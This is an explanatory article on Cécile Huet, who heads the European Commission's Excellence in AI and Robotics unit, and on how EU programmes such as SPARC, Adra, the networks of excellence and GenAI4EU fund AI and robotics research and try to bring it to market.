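# Cécile Huet on European Union policy for AI and robotics

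## Who is Cécile Huet, and what does her unit do?

Cécile Huet heads the Excellence in AI and Robotics unit at the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. The unit runs EU funding for research in both fields. Since 2024 it has been part of the Commission's AI Office, which also helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Huet joined the unit when the Commission created it in 2004 and has led it since at least October 2021.

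As a head of unit, Huet is a middle manager, below the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, the heads of the department that contains the office, and the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Her post matters mainly because the AI Office, which can demand information from AI companies about their models, also funds AI research through her unit. Robotics has also moved up the Commission's agenda. On 30 November 2026, as Bracy reported in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave its president a blueprint in which robotics is "Europe's next industrial opportunity" and could become as important as the car industry. Much of the EU's funding for the underlying research has passed through Huet's unit.

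### Career

The fullest account of her career is an undated speaker profile, Startup Luxembourg's *Cécile Huet*. She took a PhD at the University of Nice Sophia Antipolis in France, was a post-doctoral researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and then worked in industry on signal processing, which extracts useful information from sound, images or sensor readings. The profile doesn't date these steps or name the employer, but it gives 2004 as the year she joined the Commission's new robotics unit. Her slides for a July 2016 talk to would-be applicants in Paris, *Robotics in the EU programme* (Huet, 2016), are consistent with that date for the unit, describing a "dedicated unit created 12 years ago".

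Huet was the unit's deputy head by April 2015. The roboticist Sabine Hauert described her as such when interviewing her at a robotics conference in Vienna for the podcast *European Robotics with European Robotics Forum, Cécile Huet and Uwe Haass* (2015). That October, the robotics news site Robohub included her in its annual list, *25 women in robotics you need to know about* (2015). Her entry is headed "Project Officer", but the text below gives her title as deputy head, which matches the other sources. She still had the title around the end of 2017, judging by her slide deck *Robotics in H2020*, which is undated but has a timeline that begins in October 2017.

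*Robotics in the European AI Strategy* (Huet, 2021) lists Huet as acting head of unit in October 2021. The title slide of *Towards a European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI* (Huet, 2022) lists her as head of unit in May 2022. The unit's name changed from "Robotics" in 2015 to "Robotics and AI" in 2016, and later to its present title, which puts AI first.

Huet kept her unit when the AI Office started work in mid-2024. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) lists her as head of AI and robotics and Kilian Gross as head of regulation. The management around her has been less settled. The Commission named Gross to a directorship elsewhere in the department in November 2025, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). The AI safety unit had no head until December 2025, as Bertuzzi reported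 in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). Huet was still in post in September 2026. The Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) gave her the same title in *Intelligent robotics as the EU's next strategic market*, its report on a meeting at the European Parliament on 2 September.

### Her unit's place in the AI Office

Huet works in DG CNECT (also written DG CONNECT), the European Commission's department, or directorate-general, for digital policy. The Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* says the department's task is to "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies. The whole department therefore both funds and regulates, and the AI Office inherited this combination. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission created the office from a part of DG CNECT formerly called Department A. Huet's unit was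 labelled "A1" as early as 2016, which suggests that it belonged to that part well before anyone spoke of an AI Office, though the Commission may have reorganised the department in between.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units in the office and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. The office's legal powers concern general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses. It can evaluate these models, request information from the companies that provide them, and impose sanctions. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, and that its full powers would take effect that August.

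The Commission's page does not list which unit does each task, but the units' names and staffing make the split fairly clear. The regulation and compliance unit handles legal compliance with the AI Act, the AI safety unit does technical work on the risks of advanced models, and Huet's unit handles research funding. In CILabs' *Cécile Huet*, her speaker profile for a technology conference in Lisbon, she writes that her unit is "in charge of the EU funding programme" for AI and robotics research. Nothing in her slides or profiles suggests that she is involved in investigating or fining companies.

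Huet's work is easily confused with that of a separate unit, the one for AI innovation and policy coordination. That unit drafted the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's October 2025 plan to speed up the use of AI in industry and public services, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Demur Gaspard*, a profile of its deputy head. At least today, it also coordinates two networks that help companies adopt AI, according to another profile of him, the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Gaspard Demur*. One is the Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), shared sites where companies try out mature AI systems and robots in realistic conditions. The other is the European Digital Innovation Hubs (EDIHs), regional centres that advise small firms and public bodies. Huet explained both networks to audiences in 2021 and 2022, but she was presenting the Commission's whole offer rather than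 her own unit's work.

The two remaining units work on particular uses of AI. According to Major Cities of Europe's *Helen Köpman*, AI for Societal Good builds digital twins, which are computer models of real places, to help cities run more efficiently, and handles international cooperation on AI for the public good. AI in Health and Life Sciences handles policy and investment in its field, from genomic data to diagnostic tools, according to the European Cancer Organisation's *Saila Rinne*. Huet's unit therefore does not control all of the office's spending on AI.

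It is hard to say how much money the unit controls. In 2016 Huet put funding for new robotics projects at €70 million to €80 million a year, with more than 100 projects running and over 700 partners involved. Startup Luxembourg, writing in 2024 or later, describes a portfolio of projects worth up to €800 million. These figures don't show how much the unit has grown, because the first is annual funding for new robotics projects and the second is the total value of a portfolio that also includes AI. Both of her recent speaker profiles mention the €4 billion "innovation package" of January 2024. Her unit had a part in it, but it was a Commission-wide package for generative AI, not her budget.

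### The programmes behind the money

The EU funds research through seven-year programmes. The Seventh Framework Programme ran from 2007 to 2013 and, by Huet's count, put more than €550 million into robotics. Horizon 2020 covered 2014 to 2020, and Horizon Europe covers 2021 to 2027.

The Digital Europe Programme is newer than Horizon Europe, and Huet has used several slides to explain the difference between them. In 2021 she said that Horizon Europe pays for research, technological development, demonstration and pilots, up to the proof that an idea works. Digital Europe then pays for data and cloud infrastructure, test sites, training, and help for small firms and public bodies that want to use the results. In 2022 she added "technology to support the regulatory framework" to the work under Horizon Europe, meaning work on bias, transparency, robustness and security. Some of the research money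 therefore goes to tools that might help companies comply with the law her colleagues enforce.

Robotics researchers could also apply for other funding. In her 2016 slides, Huet pointed them to calls for proposals on farming, factories and border security, and to the European Research Council, which lets scientists choose their own subjects.

### How a priority becomes a project

Huet's slides from October 2021 included the topic "European Network of Excellence Centres in Robotics", which was to bring the best scientists from universities and industry together to work on the problems that keep robots from wider use. A network that fits the description, euROBIN, now has 31 member organisations in 14 EU countries and is funded by Horizon Europe. It organised the September 2026 meeting in Parliament at which Huet was a guest.

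Turning such a line on a slide into a working network begins with the work programme, the document in which the Commission lists the topics it will fund, with a budget and a type of project for each. The robotics call that closed in April 2017, which Huet presented topic by topic to her Paris audience, was worth €85 million. Research got €43 million, projects to bring technology closer to use got €30 million, and coordination, standards and competitions got €5 million. The remaining €7 million went to "pre-commercial procurement", in which public bodies pay companies to develop something that nobody sells yet. The topics could be quite specific. One was for projects of €2 million to €4 million on robots whose perception copes with natural variation, or that can check their own behaviour as they work. Some ideas for topics come from industry and academia, which at that time could formally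 propose priorities through the robotics partnership SPARC.

Next the Commission opens a call for applications, which in 2022 was open from June to November. Companies, universities and institutes form consortia and write proposals. The 2016 rules limited the technical part to 70 pages, and anything beyond that did not count.

Independent experts, who are working specialists, then help the Commission judge the proposals. In CSIC's *Interview with Juan Andrade Cetto*, Andrade Cetto, who directs a robotics institute in Barcelona, describes spending a whole week in Brussels evaluating Horizon 2020 projects. The three criteria are scientific excellence, expected impact, and the quality of the plan for carrying out the work. Huet warned applicants that these criteria overlap and told them to check their promises of impact against the text of the work programme, topic by topic.

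Winners get a grant for the project they described. Huet explained that there was no negotiation afterwards, so a proposal had to be a finished work plan, "not a sales brochure". Some consortia must then pass part of the money on to outside parties. Under one 2017 topic, they had to pass on at least half of each grant, in portions of €50,000 to €100,000. According to IIT, euROBIN has taken on 38 further partners this way.

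Huet's account of page limits and percentages dates from Horizon 2020, and such details change between programmes. But the order of events is the same under Horizon Europe.

### What a head of unit can decide

Huet does not choose the winning proposals by herself. She stressed in her slides that the private side of the partnership also had no part in the evaluation and that its members got no preferential treatment. For the same audience, she listed as "myths" the ideas that a consortium needs a partner from every part of Europe, that it needs a consultancy, and that a follow-up to an earlier project has an advantage. She advised them to do "nothing artificial" and to choose partners according to the project's needs.

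If Huet's unit shapes what European roboticists work on, it probably does so through the wording of the topics, because experts later judge every proposal against that text. Its freedom there is limited, since the European Parliament and the member states set each programme's law and overall budget, and the Commission can adopt a work programme only after a committee of national representatives has voted on it. Neither her slides nor the Commission's page on the AI Office makes clear how much of the drafting Huet does herself or what she may sign on her own authority.

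### The evidence for her views

Most of Huet's public record consists of slides she presented in an official capacity, usually to people who wanted funding. They are good evidence of what the Commission offered and how she explained it, but poor evidence of her own opinions. In the 2016 deck, the goal of at least one world-class digital innovation hub in every region comes from a speech by Günther Oettinger, then the commissioner in charge. The 2021 and 2022 decks share whole slides, almost word for word, on the AI Act and the Commission's four policy objectives. Slides also leave out whatever the speaker said aloud, including any doubts.

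She speaks more freely in only a few sources. Two from 2015 are Hauert's podcast, in which she describes the first robotics projects under Horizon 2020, and Laura Margheri's interview with her for *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine*. Short biographies need some care. Robohub wrote in October 2015 that "her focus is on robots that can help people", which sounds like a personal creed, but six months earlier the site's summary of the podcast had used nearly the same words to describe her overview of the new projects.

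Huet's seniority has not led to her being quoted much more often. After the September 2026 meeting, IIT published remarks from a member of the European Parliament and from its own scientific director, but none from Huet. Minutes of her meetings with lobbyists and other interest groups may contain more. Commission staff in management posts must publish such minutes, and the wording of the rule should cover a head of unit.

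## How has she argued that robotics research should reach the market?

In July 2016 Huet told would-be applicants in Paris that the results of robotics research "do not translate sufficiently into innovative solutions and applications". She argued that companies could benefit from understanding better what research offered, and that researchers could take ideas from what real applications needed. She also wanted robot users to take part and the whole field to commit itself. Her remedy was a public-private partnership, in which industry and researchers advise on research priorities and pledge investment, while the Commission funds and selects the projects.

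The robotics partnership, SPARC, had been running for two years by then, so Huet was explaining a policy the Commission had already adopted. She had made a similar argument in 2015, when she told Hauert about ways to fund the whole path from research projects to hubs of excellence. In Paris she could cite examples of the later stages. ROBOTT-NET, a network for passing robot technology from laboratories to manufacturers, had 24 open labs, 64 vouchers and eight pilot projects. An earlier project, ECHORD++, had shared robotics facilities in Bristol, Pisa and Paris.

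### How SPARC worked

The Commission's partner in SPARC was euRobotics, a non-profit association based in Brussels. According to euRobotics' *About SPARC*, 35 organisations founded the association in September 2012 to give European roboticists a legal body that could sign a contract with the Commission. Neelie Kroes, a Commission vice-president, and Bernd Liepert, the association's president, signed that contract in December 2013. For 2014 to 2020, the Commission committed €700 million and industry pledged €2.1 billion. In *SPARC*, a slide deck from about 2015, Bourillon called the partnership the largest civilian robotics research programme in the world. Applicants could compete only for the Commission's share, as the industry share was whatever companies chose to spend themselves.

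Members of euRobotics worked in 25 topic groups, each covering a market such as farming or healthcare, a technology, or a part of the supply chain. The groups identified gaps and set milestones, and the association compiled their work into a long technical roadmap, which Huet told applicants was "essential reading". The association used the roadmap to recommend to the Commission which topics to fund and with what type of project. The two sides discussed strategy on a joint board, and the Commission then took over. Membership did not help companies or laboratories win grants, but it gave them a say in what later grants would be for.

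For example, few of the proposals in 2014 and 2015 dealt with dependability, although an unreliable robot is unlikely to succeed outside a laboratory. The 2017 call therefore included a topic on robots that cope with faults and changing conditions.

### Did industry keep its pledge?

It's hard to tell whether companies met their pledge to invest three euros for each public euro. An early count reported by Robohub put EU funding for the robotics partnership at €190 million over the first two years of Horizon 2020, but left out private money. The fullest figures come from euRobotics' *SPARC Periodic Monitoring Report 2017*, in which the association assessed its own partnership. It estimated that companies had put €24 million of their own money into EU-funded projects that year, against €80 million of public money, or about 30 cents for each public euro.

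The association got much closer to the pledge by adding what companies spent on robotics outside those projects, which it put at €277 million, for a ratio of about 3.6. The €277 million is the midpoint between two very different estimates, €97 million based on the median company and €458 million based on the average, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.0. Only 17 of the companies that answered the survey were active in EU projects, and euRobotics acknowledged that this was too few for a statistically significant sample. Multiplying the association's own medians and averages by its count of participating companies also gives lower totals, about €50 million and €295 million, which would put the ratio between roughly 1 and 4. The association may have applied a further scaling step that it didn't explain.

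Better data might not have settled the question either. Robot makers invest in robotics with or without a partnership, and the survey could not separate the spending SPARC caused from what companies would have spent anyway.

Other promised effects were just as hard to measure. When SPARC was launched in June 2014, it was expected to create over 240,000 jobs, according to EUbusiness' *SPARC* (2014). For 2017, companies in the survey attributed 14 new jobs to funded projects, which euRobotics scaled up to 161. It also estimated that its industrial members had created about 2,600 robotics jobs outside the projects, but a single company accounted for more than 1,000 of the jobs actually reported. SPARC was also meant to raise Europe's share of the world market, but a change in the structure of the statistics had made comparison with earlier years difficult. However, the first SPARC projects had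 only just finished in 2017, and euRobotics expected effects on the market to take 10 to 20 years.

### The 2017 call

Huet spent much of her Paris talk on the €85 million call that closed in April 2017. Its €30 million for innovation projects, the ones closer to use, is most relevant to her diagnosis. Of this, €19 million was for applications that users had asked for and for filling gaps in technology or regulation. The other €11 million was for shared facilities where companies could get help with safety certification.

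euRobotics later published the number of proposals and winners for each research and innovation topic:

| Topic | Type | Proposals | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research | Research | 26 | 2 |
| Major advances in technical capabilities | Research | 58 | 2 |
| Dependability and other system abilities | Research | 27 | 2 |
| Small-company research and benchmarks | Research | 7 | 3 |
| Applications led by users | Innovation | 38 | 3 |
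| Gaps in technology or regulation | Innovation | 5 | 3 |
| Shared facilities for safety certification | Innovation | 6 | 1 |

Only 16 of the 167 proposals won, and some excellent ones were rejected. Most applicants competed for the broad topics. The narrow ones, including regulation and safety, attracted few applicants, so it seems many more roboticists wanted to build better robots than wanted to remove the practical obstacles to selling them.

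The safety money went to a project called COVR, which was to develop tools and procedures for assessing whether a given robot was safe to work with. More and more robots were working right beside people, but there was no standard way of assessing their safety, especially for untrained or vulnerable people. Like the small-company projects, COVR had to pass on much of its grant to outside parties in small portions. The Commission split the money up because small firms had done badly in the ordinary calls, with success rates of 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2015, and euRobotics found that they were readier to join small projects with less paperwork. The topic on pre-commercial procurement for smart cities also attracted a project, FABULOS, after earlier attempts at such procurement in robotics had drawn no proposals.

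Much of Huet's advice to applicants was about what would happen after the grant. She called the plan for using the results "crucial" and asked for a credible business case, a market analysis and a patent strategy. Users had to be committed for the whole project, and for user-driven innovation projects their involvement was "a must". Even applicants for scientific projects had to explain the eventual use, but she warned applicants for innovation projects against including massive amounts of research. A company worried about its commercial secrets could keep some results unpublished if it gave reasons.

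This was a sensible way to make applicants think about customers, but evaluators could judge only how convincing a business plan looked on paper, before anyone had built the robot. A consortium that wrote well about the market could win even if it never made a sale.

### Joining the AI and data communities

By October 2021, SPARC had ended and the partnership's private side was now Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, which covers all three fields under Horizon Europe. Huet urged roboticists to join so that robotics would have a strong voice there. She told them to "partner with AI & Data to build the next generation of robots" and not to work in silos. She also asked them to attract the industries that use robots by making "a comprehensive offer to their problems".

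The last point repeats her 2016 argument. A factory owner who wants to automate a packing line does not particularly care whether the solution comes from a robotics laboratory or a machine-learning group. The owner needs an arm, a camera, software that recognises the goods, and data to train it on. Under SPARC, the formal partner was an association of the robotics community alone. With Adra, the three communities were to agree on one ten-year vision, a list of barriers to adoption and a roadmap. The association still advised, and the Commission still ran the calls. Huet also told her audience to work with the EU's other partnerships, on both other technologies and particular applications.

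The idea of joining the fields was older than Adra. In 2017 euRobotics agreed to write a joint paper with the big data and internet of things associations on "Physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world. Lucilla Sioli, then the director responsible for robotics in DG CNECT, used the same term in the foreword that she and Liepert signed to the euRobotics report for that year. So by 2021 Huet was presenting roboticists with a direction that her director and euRobotics had both backed years earlier.

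It is unclear how the change has affected private investment. The European Commission (2024) reported that in the calls of Horizon Europe's partnerships, each euro from the EU came with 52 cents from other sources, compared with 9 cents in ordinary calls. Partnerships therefore seem to draw in more outside money, though far less than SPARC's three euros. But these figures are self-reported and cover dozens of partnerships, of which Adra's is only one, and the topics that get a partnership may be ones that companies would pay for anyway. In the same year, the European Court of Auditors found that AI investment had not been monitored systematically. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) defended Adra's partnership as instrumental.

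### The Robotics Catalyst

Nearly ten years after Huet's talk in Paris, the European Commission was still describing much the same problem in *Webinar recording now available*, a summary of an online event on robotics and manufacturing. The Commission said that many AI-powered robots work well in pilots but struggle to move into everyday industrial use. It wants to replace a "push" from technology developers with a "pull" from users, starting from what manufacturers need. In 2016 Huet had also asked for users to be involved, but as partners in projects that researchers and suppliers might lead, whereas users are now supposed to set the problems.

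The main instrument for this is the Robotics Catalyst, which the Commission announced in its October 2025 Apply AI Strategy and which is to build on Adra. Huet was a speaker at an Adra webinar about it on 5 November 2025. Adra's notice of the event, *Apply AI Strategy Webinar* (2025), outlines what the Commission's representatives would cover but attributes no particular remarks to her. According to the notice, Adra's role is to coordinate "acceleration pipelines", programmes that take robots for one sector from research to deployment.

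The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, a page on the robotics part of the plan, lists two actions besides the pipelines. A "skills booster" would use research projects to improve how robots handle objects, navigate and interact with people. Qualification centres would test individual robot skills, such as picking parts out of a bin, under realistic conditions. As Adra's *From pilots to productivity* explains, buyers could then compare products on reliability and safety without running in-house trials, which small firms often can't afford. The centres would partly resemble the safety-certification facilities of 2017, but would also measure whether a robot does its job well enough to be worth buying.

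Adra's *Catalyst* (February 2026), a three-page paper, describes how the scheme would run. A board of senior executives would choose "Grand Challenges", contribute money and data, and commit to buying solutions. An independent programme manager would then set several projects to compete on each challenge and stop those that fell behind. Each pipeline would start with a proof of concept, move on to development and demonstration, and end with pilot lines and integration into working plants.

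This would be a bigger change than the one from SPARC to Adra. Under the 2016 rules, a winning proposal was already the final work plan. A manager who can end a weak project halfway can rely less on a business plan, and a company's promise to buy is much better evidence of demand than a paragraph about market potential. The paper gives no budget and names no company that has made such a promise. It also does not explain how a manager with these powers would fit with EU grants, for which the Commission remains legally responsible.

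Progress by late 2026 was mixed. The Commission had planned to open a first pilot qualification centre in early 2026 at its test facility for manufacturing, but Adra still described the centres as "envisioned" in its February paper. On its website, Adra calls the whole Catalyst "proposed". The Catalyst does have a second coordinator, SPRINT Robotics, an organisation for inspection and maintenance robots. SPRINT Robotics (2025) announced a cooperation agreement with Adra that December.

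The research calls have moved faster. The first pipeline was to begin in 2025 with a Horizon Europe project on foundation models for robotics, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many machines and tasks. The Commission also announced a 2025 call for "robust and trustworthy" generative AI for robots and industrial automation, but named no winning projects. Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, a guide to EU funding topics, lists a 2026 call for new robot platforms as part of the same effort. A parallel 2026 call on robots for manufacturing covers skills such as fast and precise picking and placing, according to CORDIS's *Apply AI*, an entry in the EU's research database. A 2027 call will fund training for system integrators, the firms that fit robots into a customer's plant, because Europe has a gap in that trade, according to CORDIS.

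Another 2026 competition, run by the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for risky new technology, comes closest to what Huet wanted in Paris. According to CORDIS, applicants need a prototype tested in the lab, a difficult use case from a potential user, and a letter of intent from that user or from a robotics integrator. Getting that letter is harder than writing a section on expected impact, though the letter is not an order.

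### The Brussels demonstration

In September 2026, Huet attended a euROBIN meeting at the European Parliament, where the German member Axel Voss hosted about 170 people for a robot demonstration and debate. *Robots intelligents* (2026), an AFP report in Le Courrier du Vietnam, describes four robots clearing a breakfast table by themselves in about ten minutes. They put the milk in the fridge, threw away the packaging and loaded the dishwasher, though slowly and sometimes after several attempts. Serena Ivaldi of the French institute INRIA explained that precision comes before speed in home robots to avoid jostling people. Nearby, a robotic arm from another French institute took apart a model of an electric battery for recycling.

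euROBIN's coordinator, Alin Albu-Schäffer, told the audience that within ten years Europe should have a robotics industry as large as its car industry and a third of the world market for intelligent robots. Oddly, that is about the share Europe was supposed to have at the start. When SPARC began, euRobotics put the European share of the world robotics market at 32%. The two markets aren't the same, since the earlier figure covered all kinds of robots, but a third of the market has gone from being a description of Europe's position to being an ambitious goal.

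Speakers also brought up the sale of two of Europe's best-known robot makers, KUKA to Chinese owners and ABB's robot business to Japanese ones, as IIT reported. Both were members of euRobotics during SPARC, and Liepert, who had signed the SPARC contract, was KUKA's chief innovation officer. Pedro Lima, who heads a robotics institute in Lisbon, told AFP that some of the successes in China and the United States were based on European science, and that Europe lacked political will and money. If he is right, the better links between laboratories and users that Huet has spent a decade promoting can solve only part of the problem.

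### Is robotics a branch of AI?

Some roboticists think the Commission was wrong to join robotics and AI. The argument came up on a panel at the 2026 European Robotics Forum in Stavanger, Norway, the robotics community's main annual gathering in Europe. According to van der Hoeven (2026), in *ERF 2026*, the moderator Nabil Belbachir opened the panel with a video arguing that Europe wrongly treats robotics as a subset of AI. Michelle Williams of the energy company Aker BP agreed that robotics should be a separate strategic pillar. She argued that AI stays conceptual without robots, because someone or something still has to maintain the physical plant.

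Belbachir, who sits on the board of euRobotics, repeated the case in June with the European Parliament member Brando Benifei and Anita Krohn, vice-chair of the European Innovation Council's board. Their Science|Business article, *Robotics should drive Europe’s resilience strategy* (2026), makes the economic argument that robots depend on motors and mechanics as well as software, need more capital, take longer to develop, and have buyers who want precision, safety and proven returns. The three think a policy designed around AI will send money to generative software instead, and they want robotics to be a separate theme in the next Horizon Europe programme.

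Their main example doesn't quite support this. ABB's robot business had revenue of more than €2.3 billion in 2024 and a 12% profit margin when SoftBank of Japan moved to buy it. A company that large and profitable hardly suffered from a shortage of EU robotics grants, and a separate research theme would not have stopped the sale. To stop it, Europe would have needed a rival buyer or a government willing to block the deal, and the authors do call for a sovereignty fund and powers to intervene.

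The European Commission argues for joining the fields because AI is changing what robots can do. It says older industrial robots repeat a fixed movement, whereas robots with AI can learn, adapt and work safely beside people. *AI-powered robotics in Europe* (2026), the Commission's notice for the September event, presents machines that perceive, reason and act as a chance to turn research into industrial leadership. In her 2021 slides, Huet linked better perception and understanding to more autonomy and less need for supervision. The robots at the breakfast table suggest that there is still a lot to gain in these areas.

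The Commission seems to be right on the technical point, and its critics mostly accept it. Williams herself said that AI creates value only "when it is connected to robust sensing, actuation and autonomous assistance", which is a reason to develop the two together. The critics have a stronger case on priorities. Of the eleven barriers to adoption that Adra lists, only a few, such as the difficulty of picking objects from a jumbled bin, are clearly about a robot's intelligence. Most of the others concern cost, certification, incompatible products, fragile supply chains and a shortage of people who can install the machines. Better AI won't remove those barriers, and a programme that judges robotics mainly by its AI could easily neglect them.

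The Commission's recent calls cover some of this, particularly those on robot platforms and system integration. But Huet's 2021 slides show why roboticists might worry about their standing. The slides list "Strategy for Robotics in the world of AI" alongside health, mobility and farming as sectors within the EU's plan for AI. No public reply from Huet to the critics was found.

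## How is EU money meant to carry AI from the laboratory to use?

Robotics is one part of a larger scheme that Huet has presented for AI in general. She sums up the scheme in a diagram with the words "from the lab to the market", which appears in at least two undated slide decks. Huet's *GenAI4EU* seems to be from late 2024 or early 2025, since it lists the incoming Commission's plans and 2025 funding deadlines. Huet's *European Way to Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the ENFIELD research network, mentions a plan of 9 April 2025 and lists events in mid-May, so it is probably from the weeks in between.

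The diagram starts at the laboratory end with Adra, research projects and the Networks of Excellence Centres, in which leading laboratories do joint research. It then moves to the AI-on-Demand platform, an online catalogue of AI tools and data, followed by the TEFs and finally the EDIHs. Horizon Europe pays for the research end and Digital Europe for the market end. The diagram also shows two sources of capital for young companies, the European Innovation Council and the InvestEU programme, and a separate "ecosystem of trust" around the AI Act.

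The Commission's descriptions of the parts make the intended sequence fairly clear, though the diagram itself gives little more than their names and order. Laboratories develop methods, software and datasets and share them on the platform. A company builds a product from them and tests it at a TEF. An EDIH then helps a small manufacturer or a hospital decide whether to use it. If the company needs money to grow, it can apply to the European Innovation Council or look for an investor with InvestEU backing. In practice the steps are only loosely connected, since a company could presumably test a product that uses no EU research.

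Huet's earlier *How is Europe shaping excellence and trust in AI*, from about 2021 judging by its content, lists the same parts as ways for countries to "join forces" and pool resources. The later diagram arranges them as a path with a market at the end.

### Connecting scattered laboratories

The networks are the part closest to Huet's own job. Europe has many good AI laboratories, but they are spread over 27 countries, and the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* describes the networks as a remedy for this fragmentation. Members stay at their own institutions, and the EU money pays for joint research, staff exchanges, doctoral training and small grants to outside companies.

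The Commission has funded networks of AI excellence centres in three main rounds. The first, a Horizon 2020 call named ICT-48, was meant to make Europe "a research powerhouse for AI" and attract scientists, according to CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*. It produced four networks, AI4Media, ELISE, HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR, and a fifth project, VISION, to coordinate them. Horizon Europe calls in 2021 and 2022 brought the number of networks to nine, including euROBIN. The Commission has spent over €100 million on the networks and counts more than 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations as participants.

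In May 2022 Huet explained the third round to potential applicants. She asked for scientific progress on major problems that limit the use of AI, including systems engineering, which means making many components work together. Suitable subjects included new algorithms, "hybrid" AI that combines different approaches, and methods that learn from less data. Applicants also had to help "unify" the European AI community and give it a visible identity. The call text in CORDIS required them to show how they would complement existing networks. This was a sensible way to avoid funding the same work twice.

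She was asking a lot of one grant, because foundational research can take decades to produce something usable, whereas a company that can't get an AI system to work with its existing software needs help now. Applicants also had to follow priorities in the research agenda of Adra's partnership, and the networks contribute to that agenda through a joint agenda of their own. Researchers are well placed to know what is scientifically promising, but this lets grant recipients influence what the next round will fund.

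ENFIELD, one of the five later networks, illustrates the double task. Huet told its members that their fundamental research on "Green, Adaptive, Human-Centric, and Trustworthy AI" was highly relevant. She expected their applied work on energy, healthcare, manufacturing and space to contribute to the AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission had just published. She also suggested that they use the AI-on-Demand platform. But nearly half of her slides were about new funding, so the next step for many in the audience was probably another funding application, though some of the calls were for work closer to the market.

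### What the networks have produced

The first four networks published close to 4,000 scientific papers, by the European Commission's count. AI4Media, which works on AI for the media industry, reports over 400 publications, nearly 100 open-access software tools and more than 40 datasets. The networks also founded a joint doctoral academy. According to a project report in CORDIS, the academy has 243 students, 160 lecturers and 82 courses, and a related scheme paid for 88 exchanges.

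There is much less evidence of use outside research. The Commission's success stories include a service for detecting deepfakes, an algorithm that improves breast cancer prognosis and a chatbot for migrants, but it gives no figures for users or sales. AI4Media funded 20 outside projects from more than 150 proposals and built 11 demonstrators, which are still some way from being products. euROBIN encourages researchers more directly to share their work. In its robot competitions, teams earn credit when other teams reuse their software modules, which gives them a reason to write code that works in other laboratories.

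The networks are also small next to national programmes. *Make the European Union the right place*, a 2025 OECD review, reports that Germany spends €50 million a year on its own network of six AI centres. A single Swedish programme has €560 million until 2031. The nine EU networks together have a little over €100 million, which can pay laboratories to work together but can't do much to make them bigger. The OECD still found that cross-border collaboration between national centres "appears limited".

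### The platform and the hubs

Huet's 2022 slides describe a version of the AI-on-Demand platform for scientists, which Horizon Europe funds, and a "one stop shop" for industry and public services under Digital Europe. The platform's aims, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, include making research results reusable and letting outsiders add their own tools. In early 2024 the European Commission (2024) counted over 193,000 "AI assets" available on the platform, but this figure doesn't measure how much they were used.

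The hubs work with firms face to face, letting them try a technology before buying it, training their staff, helping them look for funding and introducing them to suppliers. One Austrian hub, for instance, assesses how ready small manufacturers are for digital technology and then helps them carry out AI projects. More than 150 EDIHs were active in 2025, according to the OECD, with at least one in every member state. Digital Europe and national governments share the cost.

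In 2024, 13.5% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 8% a year earlier. It is hard to know how much of this rise the hubs caused, because generative AI was becoming cheap and popular at the same time. Firms can also adopt AI by subscribing to an American chatbot, which requires no help from anyone on Huet's diagram and does not benefit European laboratories.

### How generative AI changed the programme

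The Commission's first big response to generative AI was its innovation package of January 2024, worth €4 billion in public and private money. More than half, €2.1 billion, was for "AI Factories", centres that give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. InvestEU was to put in €100 million and attract another €1 billion. GenAI4EU, an initiative to develop uses of generative AI in industry and society, was allotted €500 million. About €100 million was for shared projects on language technology and digital models of cities.

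Huet's slides from spring 2025 put GenAI4EU at €700 million. It is meant to spread generative AI "made in EU" through industry, public services and science by having start-ups work closely with the organisations that would use their products. In principle, this addresses the problem of the American chatbot. The money comes through many separate calls. Her earlier deck included €50 million for large AI models that handle new types of data and €25 million for an open-source European model that others could adapt.

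The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 covers computing, data, skills, adoption and simpler rules. It called for up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced processors, and for data-centre capacity to at least triple within five to seven years. Huet presented the plan to ENFIELD with a second diagram, in which the gigafactories and AI Factories come first, then the EDIHs, and then industry, the public sector and science. The older diagram includes no computers. When the Commission first funded the networks, it saw the scattering of researchers as the obstacle, but even a well-connected group can't train a large model without enough processors.

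By April 2026 the number of AI Factories had grown from 13 to 19, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026). The gigafactories were at a much earlier stage. Groups had proposed 60 sites in 16 countries, but only in response to a call for expressions of interest.

While the Apply AI Strategy was still in preparation, Huet told ENFIELD that it would look for uses of AI sector by sector and turn the EDIHs into "Experience Centres for AI". The Commission adopted the strategy that October, and by the following April it had led to dozens of funding calls worth up to €1 billion. These figures are for money on offer, so they don't yet show that more companies use AI.

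RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is meant to strengthen the laboratory stage. Huet presented it as a European AI research council that would promote foundational research. It was still a proposal in her spring 2025 slides. No later statement by her about it was found, nor any account of its status in late 2026.

### The 2025 calls

Huet's ENFIELD slides also list five upcoming Horizon Europe calls on generative AI and robotics, with a budget for each. Together they come to €170 million:

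| Subject | € million | Share | Projects expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning methods for general-purpose AI | 30 | 18% | 2 |
| Assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | 7 | 4% | About 2 |
| Generative AI for medicines, aerospace and telecoms | 45 | 26% | 3 |
| Generative AI for robots and industrial automation | 85 | 50% | About 2 |
| A central hub for GenAI4EU | 3 | 2% | 1 |

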